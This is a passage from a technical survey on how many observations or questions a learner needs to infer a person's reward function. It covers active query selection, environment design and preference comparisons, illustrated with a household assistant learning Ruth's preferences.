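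The second term, c*, measures how lopsided the questions have to be. For each action, states are mixed to minimize the largest share of the mixture in which any one candidate recommends that action. If some candidate still recommends the action everywhere, c* is 1. In the threshold search, the assistant can mix eight o'clock and midnight equally. Every candidate time then gives one "fine" and one "not fine", so c* is 0.

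With 240 candidate minutes, answers that are right 90% of the time and δ at 5%, λ is 0.1 and the guarantee requires 85 questions. The guarantee is loose, since the information minimum is 15, but doubling the number of candidate minutes adds only about seven questions.

Melo and Lopes later describe λ as depending only on the noise, but c* can affect it much more than the noise does. In the search for the vase, where each question asks about a single spot, c* is 1 − 2/|H|, so 1/λ is at least |H| and the number of questions no longer grows logarithmically.

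The theorem also has a neighbour condition, which requires a chain of neighbours between any two states. Two states are neighbours if only one candidate recommends different actions in them. The minutes of the evening satisfy this condition, since two adjacent minutes differ only for the candidate whose threshold lies between them. Ruth's ten independent preferences do not satisfy it, since half of the 1,024 candidates give different answers to the questions about mugs and pans. Ten error-free answers are still enough to identify her reward function, so the condition is sufficient for fast learning but not necessary.

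### Answers that become uncertain near the threshold

The term η depends on the noisiest state. This doesn't matter if Ruth is right 90% of the time in every state, but her answers are probably least reliable close to the threshold, where she hardly cares either way. Under the noisy-choice model, they approach 50–50 there. Binary search asks about times closer and closer to the threshold, so it ends up relying on her noisiest answers.

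Suppose her answers are 90% reliable half an hour from the threshold, and their reliability changes smoothly with the distance, as the noisy-choice formula predicts. The standard formula for the precision of an estimate, based on Fisher information, gives these numbers of answers when the learner already knows how quickly her reliability changes:

| Typical error in the estimated threshold | Questions near the threshold | Questions at random times |
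|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30 | 131 |
| 2.5 minutes | 119 | 524 |

Halving the error now takes four times as many answers in both columns. Choosing the time still cuts the number of answers needed by a factor of 4.4, but this factor is the same however accurate the estimate has to be. Choosing helps more when the preference is sharper, and the factor would be 44 if Ruth were already 90% reliable three minutes from the threshold.

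Learning theorists have studied this question for classification, where a learner predicts yes/no labels. Here, a label is Ruth's answer about one situation. Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that, for labels without noise, any passive learning algorithm can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, except in trivial cases. The result covers all hypothesis spaces of limited complexity but does not guarantee an exponential saving.

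Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, found that active learning has an advantage for every hypothesis space, even when labels can be wrong in any pattern. The leading term in the number of labels, which dominates when the required accuracy is high, is the passive one multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best hypothesis. According to *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025), earlier work showed that active learning cannot in general do much better than passive learning without assumptions about the labels.

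If the best candidate mispredicts 10% of Ruth's choices, the active learner's leading term is therefore roughly a tenth of the passive learner's, apart from constants. If it mispredicts 40%, the active learner saves much less. For a fixed error rate, the number of observations each learner needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is how much worse than the best candidate the learner may predict. Hanneke's improvement is therefore also a constant factor, which is consistent with the earlier negative results about large savings.

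A learner can need fewer labels if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that may abstain from a prediction, which is penalized only slightly less than a random guess. The number of labels then grows with a power of log(1/ε), without assuming low noise. The algorithm abstains only where the true answer is close to a coin toss, so it doesn't use up its questions on noise. In the dishwasher example, the learner would find out when Ruth clearly minds and leave a few minutes around the threshold undecided.

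### Hypothesis spaces that no question splits evenly

Choosing which situations to ask about isn't always worthwhile, even when the answers are error-free. Suppose noise bothers Ruth only during one half hour of the evening, while she listens to a radio programme, and the assistant doesn't know when that is. Seven questions about times half an hour apart are certain to include one about a time during the programme. Finding the programme's start and end to the minute takes at most five more questions each, for a total of at most 17.

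If the programme lasts only one minute, the assistant may have to ask about 239 different minutes before it finds the right one. The average is about 120, compared with 240 for times that come up at random, so choosing which minutes to ask about only halves the number needed. Binary search can't begin until the learner has found one example of each kind of answer.

Price and Zhou (2023) describe the same contrast more generally in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*. Active learning may need exponentially fewer labels than passive learning, or about as many, depending on the hypothesis space and on which examples are common. Melo and Lopes cite a related observation by Sanjoy Dasgupta, who studied when active learning helps with yes/no classification.

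Melo and Lopes conclude that active choice brings a negligible improvement at best when the learner considers all possible reward functions. Any policy is optimal for some nontrivial reward function, so the earlier count of policies applies, in which Ruth's answer in one state gave no information about the others. Their conclusion agrees with the later theorem that uniform sampling is close to optimal in the worst case.

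Even here, choosing situations saves some observations, because random situations repeat. With 100 equally common situations and a person who never makes mistakes, a learner needs about 519 random observations on average to see them all, compared with 100 questions. However, a list of questions written in advance would avoid the repeats just as well.

This makes it hard to choose a hypothesis space. If the list of candidates is short and well organized, the learner can ask questions that split it evenly, but Ruth's true reward function may not be on it. A list general enough to include whatever a person might want is less likely to miss her reward function, but there may be few questions that rule out a large share of the candidates at once.

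### Tests of generalized binary search

Melo and Lopes tested their algorithm with simulated people who answered correctly 90% of the time. For each task, they ran 200 trials of 100 questions and gave the learner 500 candidate reward functions, always including the true one. The learner identified the true reward function after about 10 questions in a driving task with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a maze with only 900 states.

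The number of states mattered little because the list of candidates was the same length in both tasks. Identifying one of 500 candidates takes about 9 bits, and each answer could provide more than one bit because it named one of four or five actions. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder because only its exit had a reward. Many candidates would then recommend the same actions in large parts of the maze, leaving fewer useful questions.

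These tests don't measure how much the learner saved by choosing, because they compared GBS-IRL only with other active methods. One asks about situations where the candidates' recommendations are most spread out, and the other computes the information gain. All three learned at a similar rate in the small tasks, although computing the information gain took far longer. The simulations also gave the learner the exact error rate, which is the case where η is zero, so the theorem does not explain the observed learning speed.

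Melo and Lopes compared active with random selection only in a separate experiment, in which the person reported rewards instead of actions. When the reward was zero everywhere except at the goal, learning was slow with both random and active selection, though active selection had some advantage. When the rewards gave guidance throughout the task, learning was also very fast with random selection.

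### A poor rule can be worse than random choice

How much active selection saves also depends on what the learner tries to maximize. Suppose the assistant always asks about the situation where Ruth's action is hardest to predict. If she likes two mugs equally, her choice between them will stay unpredictable, so the assistant could keep asking about the mugs forever and learn nothing more.

Bajgar and colleagues observed this failure with a rule from 2023 that chooses starting states by the unpredictability of the actions that follow. They tested it in a gridworld, a board on which a player moves from square to square, with a "jail" square that the player cannot leave. All actions in the jail are equivalent, so the rule always started demonstrations there and the learner never learned anything useful. Two rules based on information gain led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in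 all 16 versions of the environment.

The first active rule for IRL, published by Lopes, Melo and Montesano in 2009, has a subtler problem. It selects the state where the learner is most uncertain about the probabilities of the person's actions. Bajgar and colleagues construct an example with two states and β = 2. In the first state, the learner knows which action is better, but not whether it is worth 4 or 6 more than the other, which are equally likely. In the second state, the learner doesn't know which action is better. The rule gives the first state a score of 1.0 and the second 0.86, so the learner asks about the first.

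But in either case, the person would take the better action in the first state more than 99.9% of the time, so her answer there has an information gain of about 0.00015 bits, compared with 0.085 bits in the second state. The learner is uncertain about the size of the gap in the first state, but an ordinary answer reveals very little about it, so asking there helps neither with acting well nor with learning the reward function.

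*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares active and random choice of the starting state. In two kinds of gridworld, choosing by information gain left less uncertainty about the rewards than random choice after the same number of demonstrations, and it produced better policies. A simpler rule, which chose the state whose action values were most uncertain, did better than random choice early on in one gridworld but worse later, and it never had an advantage in the other.

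In the same experiments, a whole trajectory provided more information than one action. But the learner learned more than it did from a trajectory when it could pick the same number of separate states (about nine) to ask about. Which is better depends on whether a person finds it easier to drive for a while or to answer nine unrelated questions.

Bajgar and colleagues also found that the best rule for choosing questions depends on the goal. On a board of 100 squares with only two possible starting squares, they weighted each square by how often the learner's policy would visit it. By the 50th question, the learned policy was not measurably worse than the best one, while policies learned without this weighting did worse. When every square could be a starting square, a risk-based rule from 2018 did about as well as the rules based on information gain.

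They prove that their method finishes after a finite expected number of demonstrations. They bound that number by dividing the initial uncertainty by the smallest possible gain from the best question, but the bound is much too large to be a practical estimate. With 100 states, two actions per state, β = 2, a tolerated loss of 0.1 per decision and δ at 5%, it exceeds 200 million demonstrations. They present their result as the first such guarantee for imperfect demonstrations, although Melo and Lopes had already proved one for a finite list of candidates and a simpler kind of noise.

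### When the learner decides that it has seen enough

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) measured the saving at the point where a robot can stop asking. The robot samples reward functions from its posterior and calculates how far its policy falls short under each one. It stops asking when the shortfall is small enough with 95% confidence.

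The simulation showed the passive robot the best action in randomly chosen states, while the active robot asked about the state with the largest plausible shortfall. Across a gridworld and a simple driving task, active choice reduced the share of states the robot had to see by about 13%, without making the robot less accurate in deciding when to stop. One version of the passive robot needed to see 67% of the states. Active choice would lower this to 58% if the reduction is relative, or to 54% if it is in percentage points.

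The robot seems to have needed far fewer demonstrations when people chose which ones to give. In a study with 11 participants, it stopped after seeing 22% of the states in the gridworld and 25% in the driving task. This was over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations with the same stopping threshold, even though 14% of the participants' demonstrations in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people picked informative situations instead of random ones.

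The study did not compare the participants with a robot that chose for itself under the same conditions, so the two savings aren't directly comparable. Still, the person has an advantage in choosing examples because she knows what she wants and the robot doesn't. A passive learner with a helpful teacher may therefore need fewer observations than an active learner without one. Random selection is a poor model of such a teacher, or of a person going about her day, who may repeat the same few situations.

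### Situations that the learner has to reach first

In the settings so far, the learner could ask about any state directly. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have to travel to a state before it can ask what to do there, and it may not know how to get there. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi study this case in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using an algorithm called AceIRL. At each step, their learner observes where an action leads and receives the expert's recommended action.

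AceIRL keeps an error range for the reward in each state, and the range shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. A simple version explores the states where the accumulated uncertainty is largest. The full version estimates how much a planned route would reduce the uncertainty and ignores policies that are very unlikely to be optimal, so it doesn't visit parts of the building that no sensible policy would use.

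Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples AceIRL needs is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

min{H⁵R²SA / ε², H⁴R²SA(ε′)² / (g²ε²)}.

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, R the largest possible reward, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The first term is the same as their bound for a learner that samples every state and action equally often and can jump to any of them. In the worst case, then, having to travel does not worsen the bound. (Metelli and colleagues' lower bound has an additional factor of S, but it uses a different measure of error.)

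The second term can be smaller. It contains g, the smallest gap in value between the best action and an alternative, and ε′, the accuracy the learner had reached one round before it stopped. If the learner updates its plan often, ε′ stays close to ε and the two nearly cancel. The bound is then about H⁴R²SA/g², which does not grow as the required accuracy increases. This helps only when the best actions are clearly better than the rest.

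The simulations measured how many samples each method needed before its policy's loss fell below 40% of the difference between the best and worst possible policies. TRAVEL is an earlier adaptive algorithm that, like uniform sampling, can jump to any state.

| Environment | Random exploration | AceIRL | Uniform sampling, any state | TRAVEL, any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 17,840 | 10,780 | 1,900 | 1,560 |
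| Double Chain | 23,640 | 11,580 | 1,980 | 1,120 |
| Chain | 161 | 142 | 78 | 76 |
| Gridworld | 45 | 48 | 43 | 35 |
| Random environments | 22 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

AceIRL needed about half as many samples as random exploration in Double Chain and 40% fewer in Four Paths. In the gridworld and the random environments, the differences were within the margin of error. The simple version of AceIRL needed more samples than random exploration in Four Paths (24,180). The full version lost most of its advantage there when it updated its plan every 200 episodes instead of every 50, needing 16,160 samples.

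Being able to jump to any state reduced the number of samples needed much more than exploring cleverly did. In the two hardest environments, uniform sampling, which can jump to any state but doesn't adapt to what it learns, needed only about a tenth as many samples as random exploration. TRAVEL, which also adapts, needed 18% fewer samples than uniform sampling in Four Paths and 43% fewer in Double Chain, but more in the random environments. For Ruth's assistant, being able to ask about a situation that hasn't come up may help more than a sophisticated rule for choosing which one to ask about.

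## What can be learned by changing the environment the person acts in?

Ruth eats breakfast in the same chair every morning. It is the brightest seat at the table, because it is next to the window, and the warmest, because the heater is under the window. Under one candidate reward function, Ruth likes the light, and under another, she likes the warmth. Both predict the same chair, so their overlap ρ is exactly 1, and the assistant could watch a thousand breakfasts without telling them apart. If the assistant moves the heater to the other end of the table, one breakfast is enough, provided that Ruth always takes the seat she likes best.

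A cleverer search among the situations in one kitchen doesn't have this effect, because it can only find differences that show up in that kitchen.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

Two different reward functions can lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. If Ruth values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4, she behaves as if she valued them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each value lowers every plan's total by the same amount, and dividing by 3 only changes the units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational unidentifiability. They consider it harmless, since no decision depends on which version is right, and they remove it by setting the worst state to 0 and the best to 1.

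Other reward functions all fit the person's behaviour in the environment the learner has observed but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, as with light and warmth. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and changing the environment can remove it. A reward function that values all states equally always fits, as in Ng and Russell's test, so Amin and Singh define success only for people who prefer some states to others.

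They illustrate the problem with a grid maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, a little and pass through it when that adds no steps. Both explanations fit its behaviour from every starting square. A maze with different walls shows that the agent likes y, and another shows how much, because the agent stops at y instead of going to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, and counting only the reward for staying on each square, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x.

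### Correlated causes

A forum post, *Problems with learning values from observation*, makes a similar argument about causes. Suppose happiness depends only on the level of an imaginary brain chemical, Utopamine, and people smile when the level is above a threshold. A learner that observes Utopamine, smiles and reported happiness may wrongly conclude that smiling contributes to happiness.

The example needs the extra assumption that the learner measures Utopamine imprecisely. If the measurement were exact, a linear regression would give smiling a weight of zero, because Utopamine alone would predict happiness perfectly. The mistake becomes likely when the measurement is rough, because a smile then provides further evidence about the true Utopamine level.

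One reply to the post points out that observation can sometimes reveal causal structure. If each of the three quantities is also affected by independent factors, smiling and happiness are unrelated among people with the same level of Utopamine, while Utopamine and happiness remain correlated among people who smile equally. These patterns rule out some causal explanations, and time lags may rule out others. Another reply objects that the example is about what causes happiness rather than about anyone's values.

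The breakfast example does concern values, and there too the learner needs cases in which one feature is present without the other. A passive learner has to wait for such a case, perhaps until the heater breaks down. Moving the heater creates one immediately, but the learner needs the power to act. The post notes that learning by observation looks attractive because nobody has to give that power to a system whose values may be wrong. An assistant that learns by acting has to rearrange Ruth's kitchen before it knows what she wants.

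### Locating every reward with gambles

Amin and Singh show that a learner can find the value of each of the d states to within ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it can set up any environment with those states.

It first looks for the best state. It pairs up the states, and in each pair the person can either stay where she is permanently or move to the other state. Her choice shows which state she likes at least as much as the other. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates, and about log₂ d environments are enough to find the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

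The learner then offers the person a gamble in every remaining state. She can stay in that state for good or take the gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The gamble is worth 1 − α, so her current state is worth at most that much if she takes it and at least that much if she stays. The learner sets the next α to the middle of the range that is left, and does this for all the states at the same time.

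For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the learner needs 20 environments in total: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 6 for the gambles. For d states and an accuracy of ε, the number is of order log(d/ε).

This logarithm is the number of environments needed when the learner sees the person's whole policy in each one. The learner uses 99 choices to find the best state, 99 to find the worst and 98 × 6 = 588 to place the others, 786 in all. A single run through one of these environments contains only one informative choice, because the person then stays wherever that choice has led her. A learner that sees runs instead of policies would therefore need about 786 of them. It could not do much better, since placing 98 values in cells of width 0.02 takes 98 × log₂ 50, or 553 bits, and each choice provides at most one bit. Controlling the environment lets the learner identify a reward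 function that it otherwise could not, but the number of single actions it needs to see still grows in proportion to the number of states.

### A limited choice of environments

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to assume that a learner can change the environment arbitrarily. It may only be able to add walls to a maze, for example. They therefore give a rule for choosing from a restricted set of environments.

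Each observed policy rules out part of the space of reward functions, through Ng and Russell's inequality. For each available environment, the learner calculates the smallest volume of that space that an observation there could rule out, and it picks the environment where this volume is largest.

This greedy rule comes close to the best strategy because an observation never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier. If the best strategy can guarantee removing a certain volume with n environments, each greedy step closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to that volume. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)^B of its original size, which is less than e^(−B/n). Bringing the gap below ε therefore takes at most n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume. For a gap of 1% of V, this bound is about 4.6 times the number of environments the best strategy uses.

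A small volume can still leave a large error, though. With 100 states, a box can shrink to 1% of its original volume while each side stays over 95% of its original length.

Amin and Singh also tested the rule in simulated 10 × 10 mazes. One random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the agent's full policy in each maze, and the error is the largest mistake about any square, averaged over 20 simulations:

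| Mazes observed | Error |
|---|---|
| One maze, with the best maze and settings found | above 5 |
| 25 mazes, better of two random methods | 0.97 |
| 16 mazes, greedy rule | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes, greedy rule | 0.27 |

A learner that found the large reward but missed one of the small ones entirely would have an error of 1. Most of the improvement came from seeing more than one maze. The greedy rule reached an error of 0.97 with 16 mazes instead of 25. It may save more mazes at higher accuracy, because the random methods seemed to have stopped improving.

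### Who picks the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add a known reward for each task to the person's own, unknown reward function. A driver might get a known reward for parking in a tight space, while her unknown reward function penalises boxing in the neighbouring cars. In Ruth's kitchen, the known reward could be a payment.

If the learner picks the tasks, it can give Ruth a choice in each state between staying there and moving to a reference state worth 0. It adds a bonus or penalty to each state, and her choice shows whether her own reward plus this amount is above or below 0. By adjusting the amounts, the learner runs a binary search in all the states at once. This takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are, though each demonstration again covers every state.

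The learner no longer has to find the best and worst states first, because the payments provide a unit of measurement. They also determine the scale of the reward function, which Amin and Singh had to fix by convention, so only the constant shift remains ambiguous. For example, if a payment of 2 exactly makes up for a noisy evening, the noise lowers Ruth's reward by 2.

Amin and colleagues then consider the case where the learner does not choose the tasks, which may be the least convenient ones for it. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the learner makes a mistake, meaning that its policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball in d dimensions) that contains the true reward function, and chooses policies as if the centre were the true reward function. Each mistake shows that the true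 reward function lies on one side of a cut through the centre. The learner then replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains that half, which has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume.

For ten dimensions, each mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume. The total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε),

or about 1,065 with d = 10 and ε = 0.1. They also prove that in the worst case any learner makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In the proof, nature tests one component of the reward function at a time, each time at the point where the learner is as likely to be wrong as right. A learner that picks its own tasks tests all the components in each demonstration. Much of the difference between log(1/ε) and d log(1/ε) therefore comes from how much one demonstration reveals.

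The bound on mistakes doesn't guarantee that the learner will identify the reward function. If the task and the kitchen are the same every day, the assistant can copy Ruth's first demonstration and make no further mistakes. It will never find out whether she likes the light or the warmth, but this does no harm unless someone moves the heater.

In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the payments. The learner can then identify the reward function if the available policies differ along every combination of features. If light and warmth always go together, for example, no payment can show how much the person values each.

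These results assume that the learner sees how often the person's policy visits each state. If Ruth demonstrates only one run, Amin and colleagues have her start from the state where the learner went wrong, since she might otherwise never reach it. Their bound on the number of mistakes then gains a factor of 1/ε², because the learner has to average over chance events in the runs.

### Looking for the environment where the estimate fails

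A learner that wants to act well doesn't have to resolve every ambiguity. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the learner look for the environment in which it expects its current estimate to do worst. It picks the environment T that attains

max_T min_π E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)].

The average is over the reward functions R in the posterior. V*(R, T) is the value that someone who knew R could achieve in T, and V(π, R, T) is the value that the policy π achieves. If every policy does equally badly in an environment, as in a maze whose goals are all blocked, the difference between these values is close to zero and the rule avoids that environment. It also gives no weight to uncertainty about states that no good policy would visit.

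In one illustration, a simulated expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. In a fixed maze, the expert goes to the same goal every time, so the learner never finds the others. After two runs in each of three chosen mazes, the learner found all three goals and the strips of lava. Three randomly generated mazes were not enough to find all the goals.

The results on larger tasks are less clear. Each learner saw 50 runs and then had to use its reward function in environments it had not seen. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 is the score of a random policy:

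| Task | One environment | Random environments | Chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

In the last three tasks, a simulated body has to learn to move after changes to gravity or to the body itself. Choosing the environments gave higher scores than selecting them at random in two of the four tasks and lower scores in the other two, but no difference was larger than about 1.5 standard errors. There is stronger evidence that several environments are better than one, especially for Hopper. In Swimmer, two methods that only copied the expert's behaviour scored above 100, so learning a reward function did not help there.

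### Choosing environments by information gain

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how fast a learner improves when it chooses from a finite set of environments. The reward function is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert follows a version of the noisy-choice model with a known β. The learner succeeds if the policies it derives from its reward estimate do nearly as well as the expert's in every environment in the set.

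The method starts passively. During a warm-up, the learner requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, because its estimate is still too poor to tell which ones are informative. It then switches to active choice. For every combination of features, it estimates how strongly behaviour in a given environment responds to a change in the weights, and compares this with the information it has already collected about that combination. The largest such ratio is the environment's information gain, and the learner goes to the environment where it is highest. (This is a ratio, unlike the expected fall in bits, but it serves the same purpose.)

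After n demonstrations, the loss in the worst environment is at most of order

D × k / n,

up to logarithmic factors. Here k is the number of independent feature combinations that the set of environments can reveal, and D is a measure of dimension that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. The number of environments does not appear. If the learner keeps taking turns instead, the bound has the number of environments in place of k. With 100 kitchens and ten features, active choice makes the bound at least ten times smaller.

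Both bounds fall as 1/n, so halving the loss takes about twice as many demonstrations. Active choice improves the factor multiplying 1/n but does not give the exponential saving that binary search does. Villin and colleagues do not prove that taking turns is as slow as its bound allows. The number of environments does affect their bound on the length of the warm-up, and the guarantee holds only if the warm-up uses at most half the demonstrations.

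They also analyse a learner that picks the whole sequence of environments before seeing any demonstration. Its bound does not depend on the number of environments either, although the constants can be much larger. In theory, then, part of the benefit comes from choosing varied environments, which does not require adapting to what the expert does.

The largest saving appeared in a simulation with 100 random mazes of 49 squares. A learner that chose actively from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took turns did after 100. The guarantee does not cover this version, which has no warm-up. The version that spent a third of its demonstrations on the warm-up caught up only after about 60.

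The active learner often picked mazes in which all the goals were blocked, a choice that the rule from Kleine Buening and colleagues is meant to avoid. Under Villin and colleagues' model, an expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, and the learner can infer from this that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. A real person might give up instead, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion from her behaviour.

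In another test, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments with 20 states each. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward function, choosing among them made no difference. They also measured the loss in the worst of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The table gives this loss multiplied by 100:

| Method | Ten environments, all about equally different | Ten environments, some alike and some isolated |
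|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Information gain, with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

When the environments differed by similar amounts, cycling through them was almost as good as choosing among them. Choosing helped more when several environments were alike, because the learner could skip the repeats. Environment design did better than cycling only in the second column.

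The experts in all these maze and movement experiments were simulated, and they immediately behaved near-optimally in every new environment. Ruth would need time to get used to a rearranged kitchen, so each change might require more than the one demonstration these counts assume. Villin and colleagues show that when an expert acts on a slightly wrong reward function or with a different β, this adds an error proportional to the expert's shortfall, and more demonstrations do not remove it.

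More demonstrations also can't make up for a poor set of environments. If a new environment depends on a combination of features that no environment in the set reveals, the bound on the loss there includes a term that stays constant as n grows. An assistant that has watched Ruth in a hundred kitchens, all with the heater under the window, still can't tell where she will sit when the heater is somewhere else.

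## Do well-chosen comparison questions reduce the number of human answers needed?

Moving the heater to find out why Ruth sits by the window takes work, and she may not want her kitchen rearranged. The assistant could instead describe two breakfasts, one in a bright but cold seat and one in a warm but dark seat, and ask which she would prefer. Comparisons like this can cover situations that would be difficult or unpleasant to create. They are quick to answer, but each answer provides at most one bit of information, so a learner may need many of them.

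Most comparisons provide far less than one bit of information. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, Ruth picks the better of two options 98% of the time when it is worth 4 more, but only 55% of the time when it is worth 0.2 more. A good selection rule has to find questions on which the candidate reward functions disagree and Ruth has a clear preference.

### Volume removal and information gain

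Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, discuss two common rules for choosing the next comparison. The older one, volume removal, looks at how much probability each answer would take away from the candidates:

1. For each possible answer to a question, multiply every candidate's current probability by the probability it gives to that answer.
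2. Add up the products. The amount by which the total falls short of 1 is the volume that the answer removes.
3. Score the question by whichever answer removes less, and ask the question with the highest score.

With two possible answers, the highest score is 0.5, which a question reaches when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

Under the other rule, the learner asks the question with the highest information gain. It can calculate this as its uncertainty about Ruth's answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward function. That remaining uncertainty comes from noise in her choices.

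The two rules can disagree. Imagine that the assistant has ten equally likely candidates left and can ask one of three questions. The last three columns are in bits:

| Question | Candidates for each option | Reward gap | Volume removed | Uncertainty about the answer | Part due to noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should mug handles point left or right? | 5 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
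| Should the dishwasher run tonight or tomorrow? | 2 and 8 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.743 | 0.130 | 0.613 |
| Which of two identical evenings is better? | No difference | 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The mug question splits the candidates evenly, but Ruth hardly cares about it, so her answer is nearly random. Her answer to the dishwasher question provides about 85 times as much information, even though that question splits the candidates unevenly. Volume removal still gives the mug question the top score, and it gives the same score to a comparison between two identical evenings.

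Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) explain in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that subtracting the noise steers the learner away from questions the person would answer at random, such as which of two equally good mugs she prefers. The learner instead favours questions the person can answer confidently, which is the idea behind the title of *Asking Easy Questions*. Later work on comparisons took this rule from that paper. Ellis and colleagues report that information gain did better than volume removal on several measures.

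Ruth may need several minutes to compare two evenings that differ in ten ways, even if the model treats the question as easy because the gap in total reward is large. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also let the person adjust the weights of a few features, while the learner holds the others fixed, and see how each adjustment changes what the system would do.

### Asking about second-best options

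Comparisons can also reveal preferences that don't affect a person's best choice. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who writes a reward function for an assistant that books flights. The best option on her test list is a $7 nonstop flight, and she adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks it. She forgets to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picks one from this list. On a new list, the assistant books an overnight flight that she doesn't want.

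The method asks Alice to choose between two reward functions, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best on the list, but her choice of the second reward function shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

Comparing options in pairs can provide much more information than learning only the person's favourite. With ten options, naming the favourite provides at most 3.3 bits, because there are ten possible answers. Pairwise comparisons can reveal the complete order, which has about 3.6 million possibilities, or 21.8 bits. Each comparison still provides at most one bit, but the learner can keep asking questions after it has found the favourite.

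Mindermann and colleagues compared actively chosen questions with random ones, using simulated people and a million candidate reward functions. Identifying the right one takes about 20 bits. The learner asked 20 questions about either a list of 100 flights or a small grid with 20 hot and cold objects, then planned in 100 new environments. In the main comparison, each question offered five reward functions, so an answer could provide up to 2.3 bits. Actively chosen questions led to substantially better plans than random ones, and active choice mattered more in later questions, when little uncertainty remained and a random question was unlikely to address it. A passive learner has the same problem when it must wait for Ruth's tenth preference to come up.

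Larger questions also reduced the total loss over the 20 questions, but the simulated person answered them as accurately as smaller ones, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic.

### Differences that affect behaviour

Information gain doesn't account for how often a preference matters. Suppose the assistant is unsure about Ruth's preferences for the good china and the dishwasher, she answers without error, and all four combinations of preferences are equally likely. A question about either preference has an information gain of one bit. But if the dishwasher matters in 10% of situations and the china in 0.1%, the assistant should ask about the dishwasher first.

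Ellis and colleagues make this distinction by adding a function, f(R, R′), that measures how similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter to the designer. For each candidate question, the learner simulates receiving an answer and updating its posterior, then calculates the similarity of two reward functions drawn from the updated posterior. It asks the question with the highest expected similarity.

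In Ruth's case, f could be the share of situations in which two reward functions recommend the same action. After the dishwasher question, two randomly drawn reward functions would still differ about the china half the time, so they would recommend different actions in 0.05% of situations on average. After the china question, they would do so in 5%, so the rule selects the dishwasher question. If the assistant will work only when Ruth's sister visits, the designer can calculate f for those evenings, and the china question may come first.

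Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f with simulated answers, about 95% of which matched the true reward function. In one test, the learner asked about one robot arm's movements and then had to evaluate the movements of another arm that was feeding a patient. Their rule beat information gain by up to 85% on measures of how well the learned reward transferred to new domains. This figure compares two active methods, so it doesn't show how many fewer answers either method needs than random questioning.

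They also prove that choosing one question at a time is nearly as good as the best possible strategy under two conditions. Later answers must bring diminishing returns, as in Amin and Singh's greedy choice of mazes, and the similarity measure must meet a further condition. The usual selection rules for learning rewards do not satisfy these conditions.

### Correcting a misleading start

A learner may waste questions because it starts with wrong beliefs. Merker and colleagues study a robot that has already seen demonstrations in which the person gave little attention to one or two features. If the robot assumes those demonstrations accurately reflect what the person wants, it must use its first questions to correct what it wrongly learned.

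Their robot first sorts the features into three groups, using a language model to judge which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Its uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so choosing questions by ordinary information gain leads it to ask about them.

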